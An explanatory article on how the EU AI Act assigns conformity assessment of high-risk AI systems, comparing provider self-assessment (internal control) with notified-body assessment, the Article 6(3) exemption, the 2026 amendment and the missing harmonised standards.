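# Third-Party Audits and Self-Assessment of High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act

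## What is a conformity assessment, and what counts as self-assessment?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The lowest covers the large number of systems that pose little or no risk. High-risk systems are one level below the banned practices and include software that sorts job applications, scores loan applicants or marks exams.

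Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use in the EU, the company or public body responsible for it must show that it meets a set of legal requirements. Article 3 of the Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils these requirements, but does not specify who carries it out. For most kinds of high-risk system, the maker carries out the assessment, and only some must be assessed by an independent organisation.

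The EU borrowed this arrangement from the law on ordinary products. It may surprise anyone who expects a public agency to grant safety approval, as with medicines.

### How EU product law works

European legislators once tried to write detailed technical specifications for each product into law. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) calls this method the "Old Approach". It was slow, and since the 1980s EU legislators have mostly limited themselves to "essential requirements", which set the result a product must achieve, and left the technical detail to standards bodies, chiefly the European committees CEN and CENELEC.

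Toy safety shows how EU law and technical standards work together. EU law requires that a toy for children under three have no parts small enough to choke on, but it gives no measurements. A European standard specifies the size of a test cylinder, and any loose part that fits inside it fails. When the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a manufacturer that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity," which means authorities must treat the toy as lawful on that point unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may meet the requirement another way, but must then prove that it has done so.

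The manufacturer next compiles technical documentation, signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement, though many buyers take it for an official seal of approval. *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, lists machinery, gas appliances, radio equipment, medical equipment, toys and drones among the goods that carry it. *The 2022 Blue Guide*, from the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, explains that anyone who modifies a product so heavily that it counts as new takes on the original manufacturer's duties.

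Public authorities mostly act once a product is on sale. Market surveillance authorities inspect products, demand the documentation and can order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a product. For more dangerous products, product law often also requires a check before sale by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out these checks.

### How the AI Act applies the model to AI

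The provider in the AI Act has the same role as the manufacturer in product law. It is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, whether or not it charges. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If a software firm sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. If the chain builds the tool for itself, it is both. Deployers also have duties under the Act, but the provider is responsible for the conformity assessment.

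An AI system can become high-risk by two routes. One is through Annex I, which lists 20 EU product laws. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (hereafter "the 2026 amendment"), narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

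The amendment also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices and toys. For products in Section B, the requirements apply through the sector's own law, and the Commission must write them into machinery law in time for 2 August 2028.

The other route is Annex III, which lists particular uses of AI in eight areas. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *High-risk AI systems*, lists the areas as follows: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services and benefits; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Whether a system falls under one of these uses depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification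 of high-risk AI systems* explains that this is the purpose the provider specifies. The provider therefore has some control over its own classification, but it cannot simply disclaim a use in the small print, because the legal definition of intended purpose also covers sales material and promotional statements.

Once a system is high-risk, it must meet seven requirements, in Articles 9 to 15. They appear here as they stand in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act:

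- **Article 9, risk management:** throughout the system's life, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds it set in advance.
- **Article 10, data:** the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
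- **Article 11, technical documentation:** before the system reaches the market, the provider must draw up a file that demonstrates compliance, and must then keep it up to date.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must log events automatically, so that people can later trace how it behaved.
- **Article 13, information for deployers:** the system must come with instructions that state its purpose, its accuracy, its limits and the circumstances in which it may cause harm.
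- **Article 14, human oversight:** the people in charge of the system must be able to understand its output, override it and stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it throughout its life.

The Act requires accuracy to be "appropriate" and data to be "sufficiently representative", but it sets no numerical threshold for either. Article 9 also requires measures that reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", without saying who decides. In a self-assessment, the provider decides, at least until an authority disagrees. Harmonised standards are supposed to make these terms checkable, much as a test cylinder shows whether a toy part is small enough to choke a child. It is easy to imagine such a test for cybersecurity or logging, but much harder for risks to fundamental rights, which Article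 9 puts on the same footing as risks to health.

### Four things that go by similar names

People in this field use "self-assessment" and "audit" loosely, which obscures large differences in who does the checking and who bears the consequences if something goes wrong.

Internal control is the self-assessment that the Act makes compulsory. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 43* requires providers in seven of the eight areas of Annex III to use it, without a notified body. In the eighth area, biometrics, the route depends largely on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards. Under internal control, the provider checks its system against the requirements, signs the declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and affixes the CE mark. *Article 99* sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers that breach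 their duties under Article 16. Those duties include having a compliant system as well as following the right procedure, so a provider that completes all the paperwork for a non-compliant system is still in breach.

A provider may also decide that its system is not high-risk, even though it falls under a use in Annex III. Article 6 allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only improves work that a person has already finished. A program that files incoming job applications into folders might qualify. The CV-ranking tool would not, because it profiles people, and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that uses this exemption does no conformity assessment, but it must record its reasons, register the system in an EU database and give authorities its reasoning on request. The 2026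 amendment kept the registration requirement but removed two items from the information the provider must enter.

This decision is easy to mistake for internal control, since in both cases a company assesses its own system and keeps a file. But under internal control the provider signs a declaration that the system meets seven requirements, while under the exemption those requirements don't apply. If the provider wrongly claims the exemption, it has put a high-risk system on the market without meeting any of the duties that go with one, and Article 80 exposes it to fines if it misclassified the system to escape them. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. That summer, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft, open for consultation until 23 July.

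A voluntary self-assessment is a check that no law requires, in which a company measures itself against its own commitments, a code of conduct or a standard it has chosen. For example, the Commission's AI Pact invites companies to start complying with key obligations of the Act before they apply. A company's review of its own progress under the Pact is a self-assessment with no legal standing. The AI Act sets no fine for a poor result or for failing to finish the review. A company that misleads customers about the result may still break consumer law, which the AI Act does not change.

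A third-party audit is any examination by an organisation independent of the company, but only some of these audits have legal force. A notified body's conformity assessment does, because where the law requires its certificate, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system without one. When a consultancy, university group or testing firm examines the same system at the company's invitation, its findings may be better or worse than a notified body's, but they do not replace any step the Act requires. A provider using the internal control procedure can therefore hire an outside auditor without changing that procedure, and it still signs the declaration of conformity alone.

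Article 99 lets authorities fine a notified body that fails to meet its own obligations, up to the same maximum as a provider. Article 16 still makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance, even if a notified body has certified it. Article 99 does not list private auditors outside the notified-body system, so the Act provides no fine if one misses something serious, though its client may sue.

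### When the rules apply, and why the dates moved

The duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Act originally set their starting dates as 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The 2026 amendment postponed these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original date.

The Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators split off the AI part and fast-tracked it because of the approaching dates. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May, but the regulation's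 own footnotes date the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

The recitals of the 2026 amendment, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, give two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and member states were late in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and does not specify how accurate a system or how representative its data must be.

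Without standards, a provider working under internal control would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" and "acceptable" mean, which is a fair argument for waiting. But because of the delay, nobody has yet had to complete a conformity assessment under the Act, so any judgement of how well the two procedures work has to draw on other laws, other industries and voluntary schemes.

The delay also increases the number of systems that may never be assessed. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. The recitals of the 2026 amendment clarify that the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the tool to new customers for years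 without an assessment, provided it leaves the design unchanged. Few AI products go unchanged for that long, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on how authorities interpret "significant".

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, applies that date to all AI systems meant for public authorities, but Article 111 covers only high-risk ones.

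## Which high-risk systems must be assessed by a third party?

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out a conformity assessment. The number of people a system affects plays no part, and neither does the provider's track record. What matters is the reason the system is high-risk and, for biometric systems, whether the provider has followed harmonised standards. Since the 2026 amendment, a provider can work out its route in four steps:

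1. **Does a product law in Section A of Annex I cover the system?** If it does, and the system is high-risk, the provider follows the procedure in that law, which may or may not involve a notified body.
2. **If not, does Annex III list the system's purpose?** If it does, the provider may consider whether the exemption in Article 6(3) applies. An exempt system needs no conformity assessment.
3. **Is the purpose in points 2 to 8 of Annex III?** The provider must then use internal control.
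4. **Is it in point 1, biometrics?** A notified body is then compulsory, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications" that cover the requirements. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself when suitable standards are missing.

A provider that substantially modifies its system must have it assessed again. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

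### Jobs, credit, education and policing

Internal control is the only assessment procedure for the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. These include software that helps police judge whether evidence is reliable, software that helps officials examine asylum claims, and tools for hiring and lending.

For example, a software firm might sell a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain. No product law in Annex I covers recruitment software, so the first step does not apply. But point 4 of Annex III lists tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and the firm cannot claim the exemption because the tool profiles applicants. The firm must therefore do the assessment itself, however many employers buy the tool.

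Even a firm that applies none of the standards does the assessment itself, though it has more to prove.

### The exemption providers apply to themselves

The exemption in Article 6(3) covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished work, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. To qualify, a system must also pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions.

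Preparatory work is probably the description most open to argument. For example, the provider of a program that summarizes job applications for a recruiter, without scoring anyone, could call that preparation. But a recruiter who reads only the summaries will not see what the program left out, and this probably sometimes changes who gets an interview. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes practical examples of what does and does not qualify, though the Commission does not present them as exhaustive.

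Nobody approves a provider's decision to claim the exemption before the system goes on sale. The main protection is that others can find out about the decision afterwards, and the European Union's 2026 amendment weakened this. Under the original Annex VIII, a provider claiming the exemption had to enter in the EU database which of the four descriptions it relied on, a short summary of its grounds, and the member states where it offered the system. The amendment removed the last two items. A rejected applicant or a journalist can still look up a provider's claim that its system does only preparatory work, but only an authority can find out the provider's reasons.

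The legislators said they wanted to cut costs while keeping registration, which they still describe as crucial for public accountability. The saving looks small, since the provider must write down its reasoning anyway.

### Biometrics and the missing standards

Point 1 of Annex III covers three kinds of system: remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing their faces or other features with a database; biometric categorisation, which sorts people by sensitive characteristics; and emotion recognition, which infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. It does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock.

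Biometric systems are the only systems in Annex III for which the Act requires a notified body, and it does so only in some cases. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control and a notified body. A provider must use a notified body if it has applied only part of a standard, or if no suitable standard or specification exists. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, a notified body is required only for the restricted part.

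The only standard so far covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it in July as part of a broader set. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it. The European Parliament's briefing a week later listed no other. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says standards bodies were still working on subjects including risk management, data quality and human oversight.

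Following this first standard does not by itself qualify a biometrics provider for internal control. Article 43 makes that route depend on standards for the seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15, while the new standard covers quality management, a separate duty under Article 17. If the high-risk rules applied today, every provider of a biometric system in Annex III would need a notified body, unless the system fell under a product law with its own procedure.

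That may change before the rules apply on 2 December 2027, or soon after. Once the Official Journal cites standards covering all the requirements, a provider that follows them no longer has to use a notified body. The only Annex III requirement for outside assessment that looks firm is likely to weaken as standards arrive.

The condition makes sense because, without an agreed technical standard, someone other than the provider should judge whether a system is accurate enough or its data representative enough. But the same reasoning applies to the CV-ranking tool, which also has no standard for accuracy or data, and under Article 43 its provider judges both alone. It is not obvious why missing standards justify an independent check on face identification but not on recruitment, unless biometrics is more dangerous or there are too few assessors to cover both.

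Suppose a firm makes software that compares stadium camera images with a list of banned football fans. No Annex I law covers the software, and it performs remote biometric identification, so it falls under point 1. The exemption probably doesn't apply, because the software is meant to influence who gets in. If there are still no standards for the requirements in December 2027, the firm must have a notified body assess the software. Article 43 lets the firm choose any notified body that is competent for this kind of system.

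If the firm adapts the software so that police can search recorded footage for a suspect, it can no longer choose its assessor. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. In most countries, the market surveillance authority for these systems is likely to be the data protection authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor has the same role for systems that EU institutions will use.

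This arrangement puts a public authority in charge of the most sensitive assessments, but only under the notified-body procedure. If the firm has fully applied harmonised standards, it may choose internal control for the police version too, and then no public authority examines the system before police start using it.

### When the AI Office is responsible

The 2026 amendment added a variation for systems that the AI Office supervises directly, which fall into two groups. The first consists of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model (a model that can perform many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini). The second consists of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

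Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for the conformity assessment of any such system that is high-risk and subject to third-party assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly.

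The Commission's new role is likely to cover few systems. Article 75 excludes Annex I products from the first group, and among other high-risk systems only biometric ones can require a notified body. For a company that builds on its own model, the rule therefore applies only to biometric systems. It would cover, for example, a tool that a model developer sells to call centres for detecting anger in customers' voices. If the same developer sold a CV-ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise it once it was on the market, but the developer would still carry out the conformity assessment.

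The rule may matter more for its effect on assessors' independence. A provider normally chooses its own notified body and could favour a lenient one. Here the wording suggests that the Commission chooses, although the provider still pays the assessor directly. The AI Office also takes on an awkward double role, because it might later investigate such a system for breaking the rules after a notified body approved it on the Commission's behalf.

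### Products that contain AI

For products under Annex I, the law for each sector sets the assessment procedure. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that most of these laws draw on eight common modules, A to H, which differ in how much an assessor other than the manufacturer is involved. The AI Act's notified-body procedure for biometrics closely resembles H1, one of the stricter modules. Medical devices have their own procedures.

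Some high-risk AI products do not have to go to a notified body, even though an Annex I system is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment of the product. This is because some product laws require that assessment only from manufacturers that have not fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Under toy safety law, for example, a toymaker that follows standards covering all the safety requirements can assess its own toy. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the design.

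The amended Article 43(3) preserves that choice. Legislators added that manufacturers need not choose a third-party procedure "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system as a safety component". They kept the older condition that a manufacturer may use the self-assessment option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements.

These two provisions are hard to apply together while the AI standards are missing. For example, a manufacturer might follow every toy standard when making a ride-on car with an AI system that brakes before a collision. Under the older condition, the manufacturer must go to a notified body because it cannot apply AI standards that do not exist. But it might argue that it has to do so only because the car contains AI, which the new sentence was meant to prevent.

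The older condition probably prevails. Recital 20 of the 2026 amendment describes manufacturers relying on harmonised standards to comply with both the product law and the AI Act. This fits the reading that a manufacturer keeps its choice but must qualify for it under both laws. However, a manufacturer could still use the text to argue the opposite. The dispute will stop being important once a full set of AI standards exists.

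Medical devices, such as software that marks suspected tumours on mammograms, are a simpler case. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a notified body must generally assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, even if the manufacturer follows standards. The mammogram software is therefore high-risk under the AI Act. From 2 August 2028, the same assessment will also cover the AI requirements, so the manufacturer won't need a separate procedure. Under the amended article, the assessment also covers the quality management system that the AI Act requires, which the manufacturer may build into the one it already runs for medical devices.

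If the law on medical devices lets a manufacturer assess simpler software itself, that software is not high-risk by the Annex I route. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, see this as a general weakness, because a risk classification based on product laws takes too little account of risks specific to AI. The legislators who wrote those laws sorted products by older dangers, such as choking or electric shock, and a product that is harmless in those respects could still contain AI that makes serious mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues analysed Article 43(3) as it stood before the amendment, but their objection still applies because the amendment kept the link between high-risk status and the product law's own requirement for third-party assessment.

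Some systems fall under both annexes, and the amendment requires them to follow the procedure in the product law. This can make the assessment stricter. For example, Annex III lists software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. If only Annex III applied, the provider would use internal control. But if the software is also a medical device in a class that needs a notified body, the notified body assesses it.

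The same rule could weaken an assessment. A wristband that infers its wearer's emotions from their pulse is an emotion recognition system, but it probably also counts as radio equipment, and EU radio law lets manufacturers assess some requirements themselves whether or not they follow standards. The maker might then argue that it can avoid the notified body that Article 43 would otherwise require. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how authorities interpret "covered by" in the amended text and how they apply the condition about AI standards.

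Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery, do not go through any of these routes. Machinery law therefore determines who assesses the AI in an industrial robot.

### Why the legislators chose self-assessment

In recital 125, the legislators accepted that the complexity and risks of high-risk AI make third-party assessment important. But professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, and most of Annex III involves different kinds of risk. An organisation that can test a lift or a pressure vessel may not know how to tell whether an exam-marking program is unfair to dyslexic pupils. The legislators therefore limited third-party assessment outside product law to biometrics, at least for an initial phase.

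This argument rests on the shortage of competent assessors, which is no reason to think that providers will judge their own systems well. The provider of an exam-marking program may know no more about discrimination than the certifier does. The provider knows its system better than any outsider, but also has the most to gain from a favourable result.

Critics objected to the arrangement when the Commission proposed it in 2021. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that technical standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would in practice write the rules, and that providers would then assess their own compliance. In a joint opinion that June, the EU's data protection authorities called for third-party assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule.

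Jacobs and colleagues report that other scholars criticize the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. If they are right, sending more systems to notified bodies would achieve less than the first group of critics hoped, because providers would still have some influence over the result, though less than in self-assessment. The two criticisms are compatible, but the first calls for more outside assessment and the second for a different way of choosing and paying assessors.

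Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III without a new law, though either the Parliament or the Council can block the change. Before acting, the Commission must consider how effective internal control has been in preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have the capacity for more work. It does not yet have a record of how internal control has worked under the Act.

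## What happens in a self-assessment and in a notified-body assessment?

Under internal control, the provider checks its own high-risk system against the seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15, starting from the documents it wrote. In the other procedure, a notified body does this check, starting from the same provider-written documents. It can also request more evidence, and it audits the provider periodically afterwards.

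### The documents behind both procedures

The technical documentation covers one particular system. Annex IV of the Act lists what it must contain, including the system's purpose and design, the origin of its training data, the human oversight measures and the risk management system. It must also include test results, the metrics the provider used for accuracy and discriminatory effects, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For a CV-ranking tool, a reader should be able to find out whose past applications the provider trained it on and whether it ranks women and men differently.

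The quality management system is about the company. Article 17 lists 13 things the provider must document, including procedures for testing, managing data and reporting serious incidents, and a record of managers' responsibilities. Jacobs and colleagues explain that an assessor should look at the company as well as the product because some AI systems keep learning after sale, and others behave in ways their developers cannot fully predict. An assessor can therefore learn little from a single inspection, and what the company does when accuracy drops a year later also matters.

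The file must also include a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027. The rules start to apply to Annex III systems three months later, so providers that wait for the template will have little time to write their plans.

### Internal control, step by step

The whole procedure takes up four short paragraphs, which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. The provider carries out three checks:

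1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that its design and development process, and its monitoring after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives more detail in a non-binding guide. For the second check, the guide tells providers to collect the file, confirm that it covers every requirement, assess the system against each one and record how they did so. Depending on the requirement, the assessment could involve reading documents or running new tests.

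Annex VI mentions only examining the information in the file. The provider must already have tested the system under Article 9, but Annex VI does not require it to test again or to question the design of the first tests. If those tests were poor, the provider could still find the results satisfactory.

Annex VI also doesn't require the people who check the system to be different from the people who built it. AESIA advises providers to give the third check to qualified staff who know the system, and in a small firm those will often be its developers. A large provider may well set up a separate team, since it could face a heavy fine if the system doesn't comply.

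According to AESIA, the assessment counts as done and passed once the provider has carried out the three checks. This leaves out the case where the provider finds a fault. The provider must then correct the system before selling it, but doesn't have to tell anyone that the system failed.

The remaining steps are formal. The provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark (in digital form if the system is software) and registers itself and the system in the EU database. Nobody outside the company has to look at the file before the first sale, but the provider must keep it and the declaration for ten years, and a market surveillance authority can ask for them at any time. According to AESIA, authorities must keep what they collect confidential.

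### The notified-body procedure, step by step

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the longer procedure. The provider submits one application for its quality management system and another for the technical documentation of the AI system it wants to sell. With each, it declares in writing that it has not submitted the same application to any other notified body. This stops a provider from applying to several bodies at once and keeping the most favourable answer.

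The notified body first decides whether the provider's quality management system satisfies Article 17, and gives its reasons. If it approves, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change to the quality management system or to the list of AI systems it covers.

The body also examines the technical documentation. If the file doesn't settle the matter, the body has further powers:

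- **Data:** it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as its task requires. The provider can grant this remotely.
- **More evidence:** it can require the provider to supply further evidence or run further tests.
- **Its own tests:** if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.
- **The model:** it can examine the model, including its parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its output. It must first have exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request. EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

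A notified body can therefore certify a system without running it if the company's own tests look sound. This avoids the time and expense of repeating every test, but a flawed test can still produce a report that looks sound. For example, some of the people in the test images may also appear in the training data. The body is unlikely to discover this unless it asks for both datasets.

Annex VII doesn't specify who decides whether the notified body has exhausted all other means, and a provider could use this gap to resist giving the body access to its model. But the body has strong leverage because it can refuse to certify a system whose conformity it cannot verify.

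If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate with its conclusions and any conditions. The provider then signs the declaration, affixes the CE mark with the body's identification number and registers the system, much as it would under internal control. If the system does not conform, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. When the fault is in the training data, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again, which could be very expensive for a large model.

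Most of these steps also apply when a notified body assesses an AI product under one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I. The final amendment includes both the audit of the quality management system and the rules on examining the file and testing the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that the Commission's 2025 proposal would have added the audit but dropped those rules. Some products could then have passed on an audit of the company alone.

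### What happens after the system is on sale

Article 44 of the AI Act limits certificates to four years for Annex III systems and five years for Annex I systems. The notified body can extend a certificate for further periods of up to the same length, but must reassess the system each time.

The notified body periodically audits the provider to make sure that it still applies its quality management system. The provider must let the body into the premises where staff design, develop and test the AI. During an audit, the body may test certified systems again.

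Annex VII doesn't specify how often these audits happen or mention surprise visits. The rules for medical devices are stricter and, according to AESIA, include annual follow-up audits and unannounced on-site inspections. A notified body for AI could do the same, but a provider could reasonably prefer a body that visits less often and gives notice.

If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against the body's decisions but doesn't specify who hears appeals or who may bring them. Since the appeal provision mentions issued certificates, a competitor or a campaign group might try to challenge an approval, though providers who have been refused a certificate seem more likely to use the procedure.

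Under internal control, the provider has no certificate that could expire, and no outside body is required to audit it at set intervals. Jacobs and colleagues describe internal control as a one-time assessment with no equivalent to the notified body's surveillance. The provider must still monitor the AI system and keep its quality management system working, and a market surveillance authority can carry out inspections.

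The two procedures also differ in who decides whether a change to the system is substantial enough to need a new assessment. Under internal control, the provider decides. Under notified-body assessment, the provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or a supplement to the existing certificate.

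A firm that retrains its face-matching software on images from a new type of camera could decide under internal control that this is routine maintenance and keep selling the software, but under Annex VII it would have to ask the notified body. Because many AI products change several times a year, this difference may matter more than the first assessment.

### The two procedures compared

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
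|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider's own staff | A notified body, or a public authority for police, migration and asylum systems and those of EU institutions |
| What they check | The quality management system, the file, and whether practice matches the file | The quality management system and the file, plus the system itself if the provider's tests are inadequate |
| Access | Whatever the provider has | The file and premises; data as needed; the model as a last resort |
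| What becomes public | A database entry with the declaration and instructions for use | The same, plus the certificate |
| If the system fails | The provider corrects it before sale and need not tell anyone | The body refuses a certificate, gives the provider its reasons, and informs its supervising authority and other notified bodies |
| Who judges later changes | The provider | The notified body |
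| How long the result lasts | Until a substantial modification | Up to four or five years, with periodic audits |

Neither procedure requires anyone to publish the assessment itself. A job applicant rejected by a CV-ranking tool could look up the declaration and the instructions, but not the test results. The instructions must state the tool's accuracy, but the tests behind that figure can stay private. The database entries for police, migration and border systems are in a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. Products that are high-risk only through Annex I don't have to appear in the database.

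A provider may itself lack information about its system. Many firms build on a general-purpose model that another company developed, and they may never see its parameters or training data. The amended Article 25 requires the supplier and the provider to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This duty already existed, but the 2026 amendment added fines for breaking it. Suppliers of free, open-source tools or components are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model.

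### EN 18286 and the standards still missing

EN 18286:2026, the quality management standard in force since October 2026, is so far the only harmonised standard that helps providers with these assessments.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard released for comment, gives a good idea of what a quality management system involves, though details may have changed in the final version. In the draft, quality means complying with all the AI Act's requirements for providers, whereas in ordinary business it often means satisfying customers. The provider has to work out which rules apply to it, assign responsibilities, make sure its staff are competent, and control each stage from first design to monitoring after sale. It also has to manage suppliers, changes to the system and anything that goes wrong. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law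 firm CMS, describes this as turning Article 17 into controls that an organisation can implement and audit.

The draft lets a company add these controls to its existing quality system, such as one for medical devices. It also includes an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. The annex is "informative", which in a standard means guidance, so a provider could probably follow the standard without using the annex's consultation procedures.

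A provider that follows the quality management standard, EN 18286, gains a presumption of conformity, but it is not entirely clear that this covers the quality management duty in Article 17. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. However, the 2026 amendment also refers to a presumption of conformity with Section 3 of the Act's high-risk chapter, which includes Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC presents the standard as a way to demonstrate conformity with that article. Authorities will probably accept this broader reading, since EN 18286 would otherwise have little legal effect.

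The presumption of conformity helps with only part of an assessment. A provider can use EN 18286 for the first of its three checks under internal control, and a notified body can use it when it audits the company. But a company can meet this standard for quality management and still make an AI system that fails the Act's other requirements.

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. As of late October 2026, the Official Journal had cited none for the other nine:

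- risk management
- the quality and governance of data sets
- logging
- transparency and information for deployers
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment itself

The last of these, draft standard prEN 18285, is for assessors. The German engineering association VDE, which sells consulting on AI compliance, describes the planned contents in *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026). They include the types of evidence for each requirement, guidance on audit depth and sampling, and report templates. Without such a standard, two notified bodies could examine the same file to very different depths and both claim to have followed Annex VII.

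### What would count as enough evidence of accuracy?

Besides setting no number for "appropriate" accuracy, Article 15 doesn't specify which errors to count.

Suppose that 40,000 people attend a football match, 20 of them are banned, and software at the stadium entrance looks for the banned fans. If the software recognises 90% of banned fans and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 18 banned fans and about 40 other people. The provider could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of ordinary fans pass without being flagged, even though about seven in ten alerts would be false.

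The provider must choose its metrics and thresholds before testing, and state the resulting accuracy in the instructions. A convincing file would give both error rates, measured on images taken in real stadiums, including at night and in bad weather. It would show separate results by sex, age and skin colour, since an average can hide a much higher error rate for one group. It would explain why 40 false alerts per match are acceptable, perhaps because a steward checks identity documents before turning anyone away.

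A notified body that reads this file could ask how the firm chose the test images, check them against the training data, or order a new test on footage from a different stadium. If it still had doubts, it would have to test the software itself. It might decide that 40 false alerts are too many, but the law sets no limit, and another notified body could accept the same evidence.

If the firm later qualifies for internal control, its own staff will read the same file and decide whether it is good enough. An accuracy standard should at least make it harder to choose a metric that makes the system look better than it is. The standard seems less likely to set a single maximum error rate, because a rate that is acceptable at a stadium gate could be far too high for a police search.

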